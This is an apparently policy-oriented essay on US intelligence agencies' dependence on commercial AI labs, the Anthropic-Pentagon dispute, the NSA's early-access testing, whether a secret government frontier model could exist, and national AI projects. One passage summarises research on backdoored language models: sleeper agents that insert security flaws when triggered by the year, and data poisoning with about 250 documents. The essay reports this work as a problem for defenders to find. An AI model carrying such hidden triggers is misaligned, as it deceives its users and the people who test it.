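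In June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in an export control dispute. The dispute was apparently over the administration's ban on foreign citizens using Anthropic's model, which applied even to some of the engineers who had developed it. The administration lifted the ban after two weeks without a public explanation. It is unclear why a rule about foreigners interrupted work at an agency that employs American citizens. A copy on a sealed network should have kept running, so the affected staff were probably using a service that Anthropic controlled, although government lawyers could also have told them to stop.

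The NSA lost a tool because another part of the US government had imposed a rule on the supplier, Anthropic, which had not refused the agency anything. An agency that buys from a company is exposed to whatever happens to that company, including lawsuits, bankruptcy, sanctions and political feuds.

### What the Pentagon's break with Anthropic cost

Until early 2026, Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, so a dispute with Anthropic, Claude's developer, put most of the Pentagon's classified AI work at risk.

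Anthropic's usage terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", but its chief executive, Amodei, refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during that period.

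In July the Air Force told many contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to stand by. Pentagon officials said in August that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other frontier models. They also said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release. If they are right, a large organisation can replace an ordinary model fairly quickly, at least when other companies are willing to supply one.

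Mythos was harder to replace. It appeared barely two months after the February meeting, and the Pentagon had just barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet. "Panic set in," a former official said. Other developers, including OpenAI, have since released models with similar capabilities, so the problem was acute for only a few months. But having several suppliers does not help while one is clearly ahead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, said in May that relying too heavily on one AI company had been a mistake.

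The lawsuit that followed was partly about who controls a model after delivery. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after the models or their updates reached the department. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". On 25 September a majority of two judges upheld the exclusion. They reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

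Both descriptions are accurate. A company that cannot touch today's copy still decides how the next one will behave. The government could keep the old copy, but it would age quickly. If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a model kept for 180 days has had less than half as much training compute as the newest one:

5^(−180/365) ≈ 0.45

The majority also held that the law on supply-chain risk does not require a bad motive. Michael had written that the Pentagon feared the software might stop working, after an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Judge Henderson dissented, reasoning that the law covered subversion and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product. The judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's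 demands or risk the same label. That is a fair worry for companies, and it could hurt agencies too if good suppliers decide that government work is too risky.

The dispute was unresolved in early December, and the exclusion remained in force. In August, a California court had set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since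 2018.

### The order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the NSA a formal role in testing companies' models. Participation is voluntary. An earlier draft would have required companies to submit their models for review, but Trump dropped it in May after advisers objected that its 90-day review was too strict.

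Officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others. A developer can ask about a model still in development.

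If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Those partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the government helps to choose them. For example, if a company plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could begin testing on 2 August, two months before the public release.

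That is a real advantage for an agency that needs to fix its networks before criminals get the same tool. It is a small lead in the technology itself. At fivefold growth a year, the training compute of the largest models rises by about 14% in 30 days:

5^(30/365) ≈ 1.14

The company also has the model before and during those 30 days, so early access can put an agency ahead of the public but not ahead of the developer.

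The order does not specify whether "access" means a login or a copy of the weights. It requires protection for the developer's intellectual property, so a login or a tightly guarded copy is more likely than a copy the NSA could freely study and modify. One clause prevents the order from being used to require a licence or any other approval before a company develops or releases a model.

### The directive on suppliers and control

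Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum on how security agencies buy and use models, replacing the Biden administration's policy. The White House criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

The memorandum's most demanding rule requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

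An open-weight model on a government machine meets that standard easily. An installed copy mostly meets it too, because the agency can refuse an update and keep the version it has. A company-run service does not meet it technically, since whoever runs the servers can switch it off, so the agency has only the contract to rely on. Even a perfect contract of this kind protects only the system an agency already has, whereas the D.C. Circuit was worried about the next version.

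Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law permits. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year for purposes such as testing and mission-critical work, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. These exceptions resemble what the White House had already done for the NSA and Mythos. They also limit how seriously suppliers will take the threat of losing a contract, because agencies will find it hardest to do without the company that has the best model.

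The memorandum also directs the NSA and other agencies to partner with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, which may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and securing data centres. The NSA has a direct interest in this, because a foreign service that stole the weights of a model the NSA relied on could study the model for blind spots.

### How voluntary the testing is

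Outsiders cannot easily check how the programme works. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to release key documents, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials did tell developers that open-weight models would be exempt. An executive at one company objected that those models can be just as dangerous. This is hard to dispute, though testing before release would do little about models from Chinese developers.

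The government has applied more pressure than the order's wording suggests. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and grant access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The public release followed in July, so the delay was probably short. In August officials called in the largest developers and told them the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems.

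On 6 December VandeHei went further, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name the models or the officials, or explain whether companies withheld the "rejected" models or only changed them. The claim is still plausible, because the two-week ban on foreign users showed every lab that the government could hurt it without a licensing law, and a company in that position may treat a request as an order. In the private talks on cryptography, officials similarly asked labs to pause some research.

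Foreign agencies have less influence. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain has a respected testing institute and one of the closest intelligence relationships with Washington, so if it has to wait for American models, most other countries can expect to wait longer.

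The NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption emergency, according to VandeHei. This work is expensive, but published figures do not show how much the NSA is spending on it in 2026. The New York Times reported in August that the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and other security agencies had already spent billions on AI. That total covers more than the NSA's tests, including weapons development, tests of military networks, and tests of whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes.

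Testing models teaches an agency's staff only some of the skills they would need to train one. They learn to find weaknesses, measure abilities and run large models securely, but they gain none of the labs' unwritten knowledge of pretraining.

### Does access replace building?

For most intelligence work, access to a company's model is an adequate substitute for building one. An analyst who needs a translation, a summary or a search through a million messages gains nothing from the agency having trained the model itself. The NSA could even use Mythos when ordinary customers could not.

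An agency does not learn how the company trained the model, which matters most where an enemy might have interfered. Tests show only how a model behaves on the inputs tried. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who never tested the model with 2024 in the prompt would have missed the flaws. An agency with the full training data and records would be more likely to find such hidden behaviour, but could still miss it.

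An agency that trained its own model on web text would still risk backdoors from planted documents, and would probably have less experience than the labs in dealing with them. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could install a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models grew.

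### The case for relying on companies

Cost is the most obvious reason to buy a model rather than build one. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together they are worth up to $800 million, about 3% of the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI's research and training compute probably cost in 2026. The agreements do not cover unlimited use, and secure installation costs extra. But an agency that buys a model shares the cost of training with millions of other customers, and the company bears the loss if a training run fails.

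An agency that has contracts with both OpenAI and Google can also switch to Google's next model in days or weeks if it is better than OpenAI's. A government that had spent $9 billion on its own model would be under great pressure to keep using it after better ones appeared.

There is also a civil liberties argument for relying on company-owned models, though the Pentagon would reject it. A company can refuse to let its model be used for mass surveillance, and its refusal may alert the public. If the government owned the model, nobody outside the government could refuse. Hegseth replied to Anthropic that Raytheon does not dictate how the military fires its missiles, and that elected governments should make these decisions. That is a serious objection, since nobody elected Amodei. But the comparison is imperfect, because a model, unlike a missile, is trained to follow some orders and not others.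 Someone has to decide which orders it follows, and neither a company's terms of service nor a secret government decision is a very satisfactory way to do that.

### The case for a government-owned model

Supporters of public AI, such as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, worry that a state that cannot operate in wartime without a private company has given that company a kind of veto, even if the company never uses it. If an agency owned its model, only the law would restrict the model's use, and no one could withhold it in a dispute. Cleared staff could inspect everything that went into it. The agency would also never have to tell a supplier what it wanted the model to do. A company would learn a lot about an agency's targets from a request for a custom model that is good at a particular dialect or kind of industrial controller.

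These are good reasons for an agency to own a model, but that model doesn't have to be at the frontier. An agency could keep an open-weight model, retrained for its own needs, as a reserve for tasks that must not stop, and use company models for everything else. The reserve model would be perhaps six months to a year behind the frontier. That lag would hardly matter for translating intercepts or searching files, but it might matter a great deal for finding software flaws before an adversary does.

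Governments could also buy stronger rights from companies. A contract might let the agency keep running a delivered copy after the relationship ends, retrain it on secret material, and have cleared inspectors examine the training records. Companies would resist some of these terms, because a leaked copy of the weights could destroy much of a model's commercial value. They would also charge more, but the rights would probably still cost far less than a training programme, and they would directly address the problems that Mythos 5 and the Pentagon dispute exposed.

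For the next few years, an intelligence agency seems better off buying models from several companies, with open-weight models in reserve, than building its own frontier model. This depends on the companies continuing to sell their best models. The early access period in the June order is measured back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins for a model that a lab keeps entirely for itself. If a lab decided that its strongest model was more valuable for its own research than as a product, the NSA could ask for access, but the order would not require the company to agree.

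## Whether a secret frontier model could exist

If a lab can keep its strongest model to itself, a government might be able to do the same. Some people believe that the US government already has a secret model more powerful than any from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that its contracts with those companies are minor or a cover.

The belief that a secret frontier model could exist has some basis. GCHQ and the NSA kept discoveries in cryptography secret for years. A 2007 law requires ODNI to disclose the total intelligence budget, but ODNI discloses almost nothing about what the money buys. The government can also require companies to stay silent. Under PRISM, a programme that began in 2007, the NSA obtained customers' messages from Microsoft, Google and other firms. The public learned of it only in 2013, from Edward Snowden.

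People who work on AI mostly reject the idea of a secret frontier model. They point out that such stories tend to come third-hand, from someone who cannot name a source. They also doubt that anyone could hire the right people, or spend a trillion dollars on data centres and chip factories, without being noticed. They respond to the historical comparison with cryptography by arguing that it was the NSA's own specialty, whereas language models are ordinary commercial products. Many sceptics accept that agencies may lead on small models for particular military tasks, or may get versions of company models with fewer restrictions than the public ones.

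Most of this argument is persuasive, but the trillion-dollar figure is not. An agency could buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, and OpenAI's research and training compute probably cost about $25 billion in 2026. A government could conceivably hide spending on that scale, though it would have more trouble hiding what it bought.

### What a training run would leave behind

Electricity is the easiest trace to calculate. Consider a cluster of 160,000 H100-equivalents, about what the agencies' $9 billion chip request might buy if hardware were expensive. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts and that cooling and other overheads add 10%:

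160,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW × 1.1 ≈ 224,000 kW, or 224 megawatts

Newer chips don't change the power requirement much. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the cluster would need 185 megawatts before cooling and roughly 220 to 260 megawatts with cooling.

The NSA's best-known computing site, the Utah Data Center, needs 65 megawatts and has its own substation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2013). The hypothetical cluster would use about three and a half times as much power. Mccombs (2013), in *US state home to new mega-warehouse for data*, gave the Utah site's location and floor area of 1.5 million square feet, with an aerial photograph, before it opened. The NSA kept the storage capacity classified, however, and outsiders could only guess at it.

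Even a 224-megawatt cluster would not give the government a lead. A 100-day training run on it would be about a ninth the size of the largest run expected in December 2026 if runs keep growing fivefold a year. Matching that run in the same time would take nine such clusters, which would draw about two gigawatts, as much as 31 Utah Data Centers. An agency could use less power only if it had a much better training method or trained for much longer.

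The agency could split the training between sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, so this is practical. Three 75-megawatt sites would each attract less attention than one 224-megawatt site, but the agency would need fast links between them and three sets of builders, guards and technicians.

Buying the chips would also leave evidence. An order for 160,000 H100s means 20,000 servers, and staff at Nvidia, the server maker and the shipping firms would all handle part of it. The agency would also need people who had done a large pretraining run. Few people have, their colleagues know where they work, and a lab would notice if several left for jobs they could not describe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb,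 and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence would reveal less now, because labs already keep their training methods private.

Finally, the intelligence and appropriations committees in Congress see the classified budget, but the published total is little help to anyone else. The flat request for the national programme rules out a large open increase, but funding could still come from other work or from the Pentagon's secret accounts. Taking $25 billion a year from existing programmes would anger the officials and contractors who lost the money, some of whom talk to reporters.

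### How outsiders count data centres and chips

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images. In one case its researchers read that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives the power available for computing:

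computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Permits are useful because a developer normally has to tell the local authorities how many diesel generators it will install, since the generators pollute the air.

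About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 200 megawatts, the true figure is usually between about 140 and 280. Occasional errors are far larger. Epoch's researchers once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Errors of that kind matter less here than sites missing from the database. On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in data centres below 100 megawatts, which are easier to overlook, or outside the United States, where coverage is thinner. The database would be fairly likely to include a single 224-megawatt site in the US, but it could easily miss three small ones.

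Epoch AI's method does not work on Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. This gap is especially relevant to intelligence agencies because Amazon runs most of their classified cloud. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but for now one of these buildings is a good place to hide a cluster from this kind of analysis.

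SemiAnalysis, a research firm mentioned in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also sells its own satellite-based estimates to companies. Its customers want to know what their competitors are building, so a large unexplained site would interest them. Analysts can also examine sites in China, though they usually have fewer permits to consult. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

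As a second check, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from its revenue and prices, then assigns them to owners using company disclosures, spending figures and analysts' reports. The five largest cloud and technology companies own about 60% of the computing capacity of these chips. Epoch AI can estimate the shares of some other owners, but it has no full breakdown for roughly a quarter of the total. Nvidia chips make up most of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so that quarter is at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The hypothetical cluster would be at most about 6% of it.

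Most of the unexplained chips probably have ordinary explanations. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by foreign governments, businesses that buy their own hardware, and the US national laboratories. But the figures don't rule out a secret government buyer, and at first they also left out a large illegal trade. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Even the low figure is nearly twice the size of the hypothetical cluster. Indictments and missing shipments show that the trade exists, but outsiders cannot say where most of the chips went, so a secret Chinese project would be harder to rule out than an American one.

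### Hiding an idea and hiding a plant

In 2026 the press reported both the $9 billion chip request and the security agencies' spending on AI tests, which suggests that funding for computing is hard to keep secret. The cryptography findings stayed secret longer, until the NSA's warning in December.

Even so, outsiders had noticed that something was happening and guessed wrong about what it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, before the warning, rumours spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have still not published their methods. A training cluster is harder to hide than a mathematical result, which can stay within a small group because it fits in a document, since the cluster needs electricians, planners, suppliers and a grid connection.

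Governments have hidden industrial products before. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981 but did not acknowledge it until 1988. Newspapers had reported on a stealth fighter years earlier, and in 1986 a toy company sold a model kit based on a wrong guess at its shape. As with the Utah centre, the state hid the aircraft's details much better than its existence.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of evidence should count. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% belief that the government has a secret frontier model which needed a large plant. Suppose also that such a project would have had a 10% chance of leaving no credible public sign by now, and that if there were no project, the chance of seeing no such sign would be 95%, since false alarms happen. The reader's belief should then fall to:

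(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

A secret training method that fits in a short note, by contrast, might have a 90% chance of leaving no sign, in which case the same calculation gives 4.7%, close to the reader's starting estimate. These inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks the state is better at hiding buildings will get a higher first figure. Even so, the lack of public signs is good evidence against a secret plant, though it is almost no evidence against a secret method.

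The agencies' chip shortage and the NSA's reliance on Mythos also count against a secret model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, told reporters that the intelligence community "needs the frontier", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A cover story that included a public fight with a supplier and a shortage of chips would itself harm the agencies. One can still suppose that all of this is cover, or that a tiny unit has a model the rest of the NSA does not know about, but no evidence could disprove a theory that treats every sign of dependence as proof of deception.

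### Models that would be easier to hide

Some secret models almost certainly exist, because small ones leave hardly any trace. Unit 8200's Arabic model might have been trained on 256 H100s, which would draw about 360 kilowatts by Berg and Ho's figures. An ordinary office building could supply that. An agency might well have the world's best model for one dialect, one type of radar signal or one family of malware, but that would not mean it was ahead in general ability.

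A privately altered copy of a company's model would be nearly as easy to hide, and much more capable. The agency or the company could fine-tune it on secret material and remove its usual refusals, and only a small group would need to know. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a forum discussion from May 2026, is about this kind of special access. There is good evidence that such access exists, since the NSA had Mythos when the public did not. The government can also widen the gap between its access and the public's without training anything. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organisations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

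Such a model could be better than anything on sale, but the lab that trained it would normally have something as good or better. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the best capabilities are in undisclosed models that only AI companies' staff can use, and calls this a loophole in the government's testing programme. The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, which supports the claim that the best capabilities are undisclosed. To be the most capable, a secret government model would therefore have to outperform systems that the government may not have seen.

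A secret frontier model would be hardest to rule out if a contractor trained it on rented commercial chips. The data centre would already have an ordinary commercial purpose, and Epoch AI says the identity of a data centre's users is often secret. Fortune (2026) notes that the infrastructure companies behind military AI get less media attention for this work than the famous labs do. The contractor could pretrain the model on public text without using a classified network, then hand over the weights to the agency.

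The rent would be surprisingly modest. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price that Epoch AI uses for 2025, a 100-day run on the hypothetical cluster would cost:

160,000 × 2,400 hours × $2 ≈ $770 million

After the 30% rise in computing rental prices in 2026, the training run alone would cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of the combined budget of the two US intelligence programmes. The whole effort, including as much experimentation as the labs need, might cost $4 billion to $10 billion, which would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

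The contractor would still struggle to get the chips. Its cluster would take up nearly a fifth of the computing capacity that CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, owned at the end of 2025. Other customers were competing for the same capacity, and the cloud company's staff would wonder who had suddenly rented so much. The contractor would also need an experienced training team. If it succeeded, it would have a model of roughly mid-2025 scale. A secret model of that scale is quite possible, but one that leads the labs, trained with nine times as much computing, is very unlikely.

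### What should change a reader's mind

Physical evidence would matter most. A site of several hundred megawatts, with the cooling equipment of an AI data centre and no plausible commercial user, would be worth taking seriously, especially on federal land. It would not be enough alone, because the agencies also need chips to run company models, and many ordinary data centre tenants keep their identities secret. The evidence would be much stronger if a dozen pretraining specialists also left different labs within a few months for employers they would not name, or if members of the intelligence committees began to complain about an AI programme they could not discuss.

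A change in how agencies treat the labs would also be informative. For example, if the NSA let its access to the best company model lapse and nobody there seemed worried, that would suggest it had an alternative.

Leaked documents would be stronger evidence than leaked claims. If internal papers described a new training method, outsiders could test it on small models, and a large volume of internal correspondence would be hard to fake convincingly. A single anonymous official's word is weak evidence. So is a headline that an agency has "its own" language model, since that usually means an application or a fine-tuned copy of an existing model.

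Evidence could also strengthen the case against a secret model, as the Snowden documents did for a secret quantum computer. A similar leak showing that the NSA paid companies large sums for AI and did only small training runs itself would almost rule out a secret NSA model, but not a Chinese one.

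## What a national project could change

An intelligence agency with $9 billion might train a model of roughly mid-2025 scale. The US government as a whole could do far more, because Congress can approve much larger sums and the president has legal powers over private industry that no agency head has. A national project would pool the country's AI chips, money and researchers in one government-led programme. Supporters usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

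In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission also wanted Congress to permit multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies. Critics objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build such systems. Congress had not set up the programme by early December 2026. The closest equivalent, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, is meant for science.

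### What the law allows

Funding is legally the simplest part. Congress can appropriate any sum and let an agency spend it over several years. However, the stopgap law signed in September blocks projects that had no money in fiscal 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress can also fund industry through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Title III lets the president offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand production for national defence. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is over three times what the intelligence agencies wanted for chips, but the main items listed are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

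An administration has a lot of freedom in spending Defense Production Act money. In 2025 Congress provided $1 billion, and the administration has used it for coal plants, a gas pipeline and other energy projects, some of them in districts with close elections, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). One grant of up to $50 million should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The president had already declared power lines and transformers essential to national defence, so the government could help power an AI cluster in the same way.

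Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that its best-established use is to put government orders ahead of others. If the government ordered 100,000 chips from Nvidia under this power, Nvidia would have to fill that order first. The president must first find that the material is scarce, that defence needs it, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify in 2026. An agency would still have to pay for the chips, but it would no longer have to wait behind companies that had reserved capacity years ahead.

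Pooling the chips that companies already own is harder. Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and require companies to accept contracts. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how courts would treat an order to give one company's data centre to another's researchers. Companies could instead pool chips voluntarily under Title VII, which protects some agreements between competitors from antitrust law.

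The government would have a weaker case for ordering a lab to train a model. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in their dispute over the limits on Claude, but the Pentagon ended up excluding the company instead. Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding Claude without the contract's usage limits and demanding that it be retrained to remove its refusals. The first might count as the same product on different terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The second looks much more like a new product, and by default, regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining would also raise free speech questions that courts have not settled. By this reasoning, the Act would be much more useful for getting chips than for getting a lab's expertise.

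The president cannot use the Act to seize a lab. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. A takeover today would need either a new law or willing sellers. Even under a new law, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners for the property it took. Buying a majority of Anthropic would cost over $1 trillion if the company is worth the $2 trillion that the press thought possible in 2026.

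Most of the Act's remaining powers are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The stopgap bill moved that date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I priority orders to declared national, natural or public health emergencies. A president could still issue those orders for AI by declaring an emergency over it.

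### How large a model the country could train

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run that a national project could manage. They assumed that the government would consolidate companies' computing power and spend as large a share of the economy as earlier national efforts had. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo cost 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Their main calculation uses three years of spending at Apollo's level:

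0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 at the start is the share of the money that buys hardware. The brackets add up three years of purchases, with chips delivering 30% more computing per dollar each year. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price, and a 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The last two numbers in the formula assume that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed and that 8-bit precision doubles that speed.

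Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales forward and estimated that the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day training run on those chips would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The total would be about 1.8 × 10^29 with the utilisation and precision of the first calculation. This is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29, which is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

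Companies' own training runs are growing too, so the lead would be much smaller than that ratio suggests. If the largest run reaches 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 and grows fivefold in the following year, companies will be at 2.5 × 10^28 by the end of 2027. The project's run would be eight times as large, which amounts to a lead of about 15 months:

ln 8 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.3 years

Berg and Ho expected a gain of about two years from the whole effort, and about one year from pooling the chips alone.

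The assumed spending no longer looks extraordinary beside what companies spend.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as a share of today's economy | $122 billion |
| Both US intelligence programmes, fiscal 2027 request | $131.9 billion |
| Apollo at its peak, as a share of today's economy | $244 billion |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $725 billion |

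The four technology companies planned to spend about three times as much in 2026 as an Apollo-sized project would, although some of that money is for other things or sites abroad. If the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents merely doubled in 2026 and American companies owned two-thirds of the new total, they would have the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected a year later. A national project would therefore add more by giving one team most of the chips than by spending money.

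The country's AI chips are already in use, so a 100-day training run on most of them would shut down ChatGPT, Claude and many other services, including some that the government uses. A president could probably justify that only in a war or a similar emergency.

The estimate is weakest on electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. But they appear to assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws only 40% of its full power, when in practice it draws far more. At the Abilene site's ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the requirement would be:

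27,000,000 ÷ 864 ≈ 31,000 megawatts, or 31 gigawatts

Newer chips will need less electricity, and the project could train across many existing sites. But if the actual requirement is close to 31 gigawatts, using a single site will not be feasible by 2027. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The Act's requisition authority ended in 1953, so the government would have to rely on its allocation authority, which has been little tested.

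Berg and Ho mention other problems. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted a project, and a very large order would push up prices. A big increase in scale also requires a series of trial runs, which take time whatever the budget. They allowed two and a half years for all this, but no project was under way by December 2026, which left only about a year.

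### Security against speed

Some supporters of a national project care more about preventing theft than about scale. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, spent a year studying how the government could secure such a project and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former special forces operators. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), concludes that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. According to the report, staff at one lab joked that they worked for the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything they did. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, but some cases are public, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets for Chinese firms.

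A government takeover would not by itself make the equipment safe. American data centres contain many Chinese-made components, some of which an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris therefore want the government to start work early on a secure new data centre of about a gigawatt. With the same computing power per gigawatt as Abilene, the site would hold about 860,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and a thirtieth of the 27 million in Epoch AI's estimate. It would take years before a project could have both the country's full computing power and facilities built for security from the start.

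Staffing involves a similar trade-off. Harris and Harris consider the many Chinese nationals at American labs a risk, but a project that excluded them would lose some of the best researchers. Strict secrecy might not work anyway. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and fenced towns, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. A single project would at least be easier to guard than several competing labs, although a spy who got in could steal everything at once.

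### The 2026 debate on nationalisation

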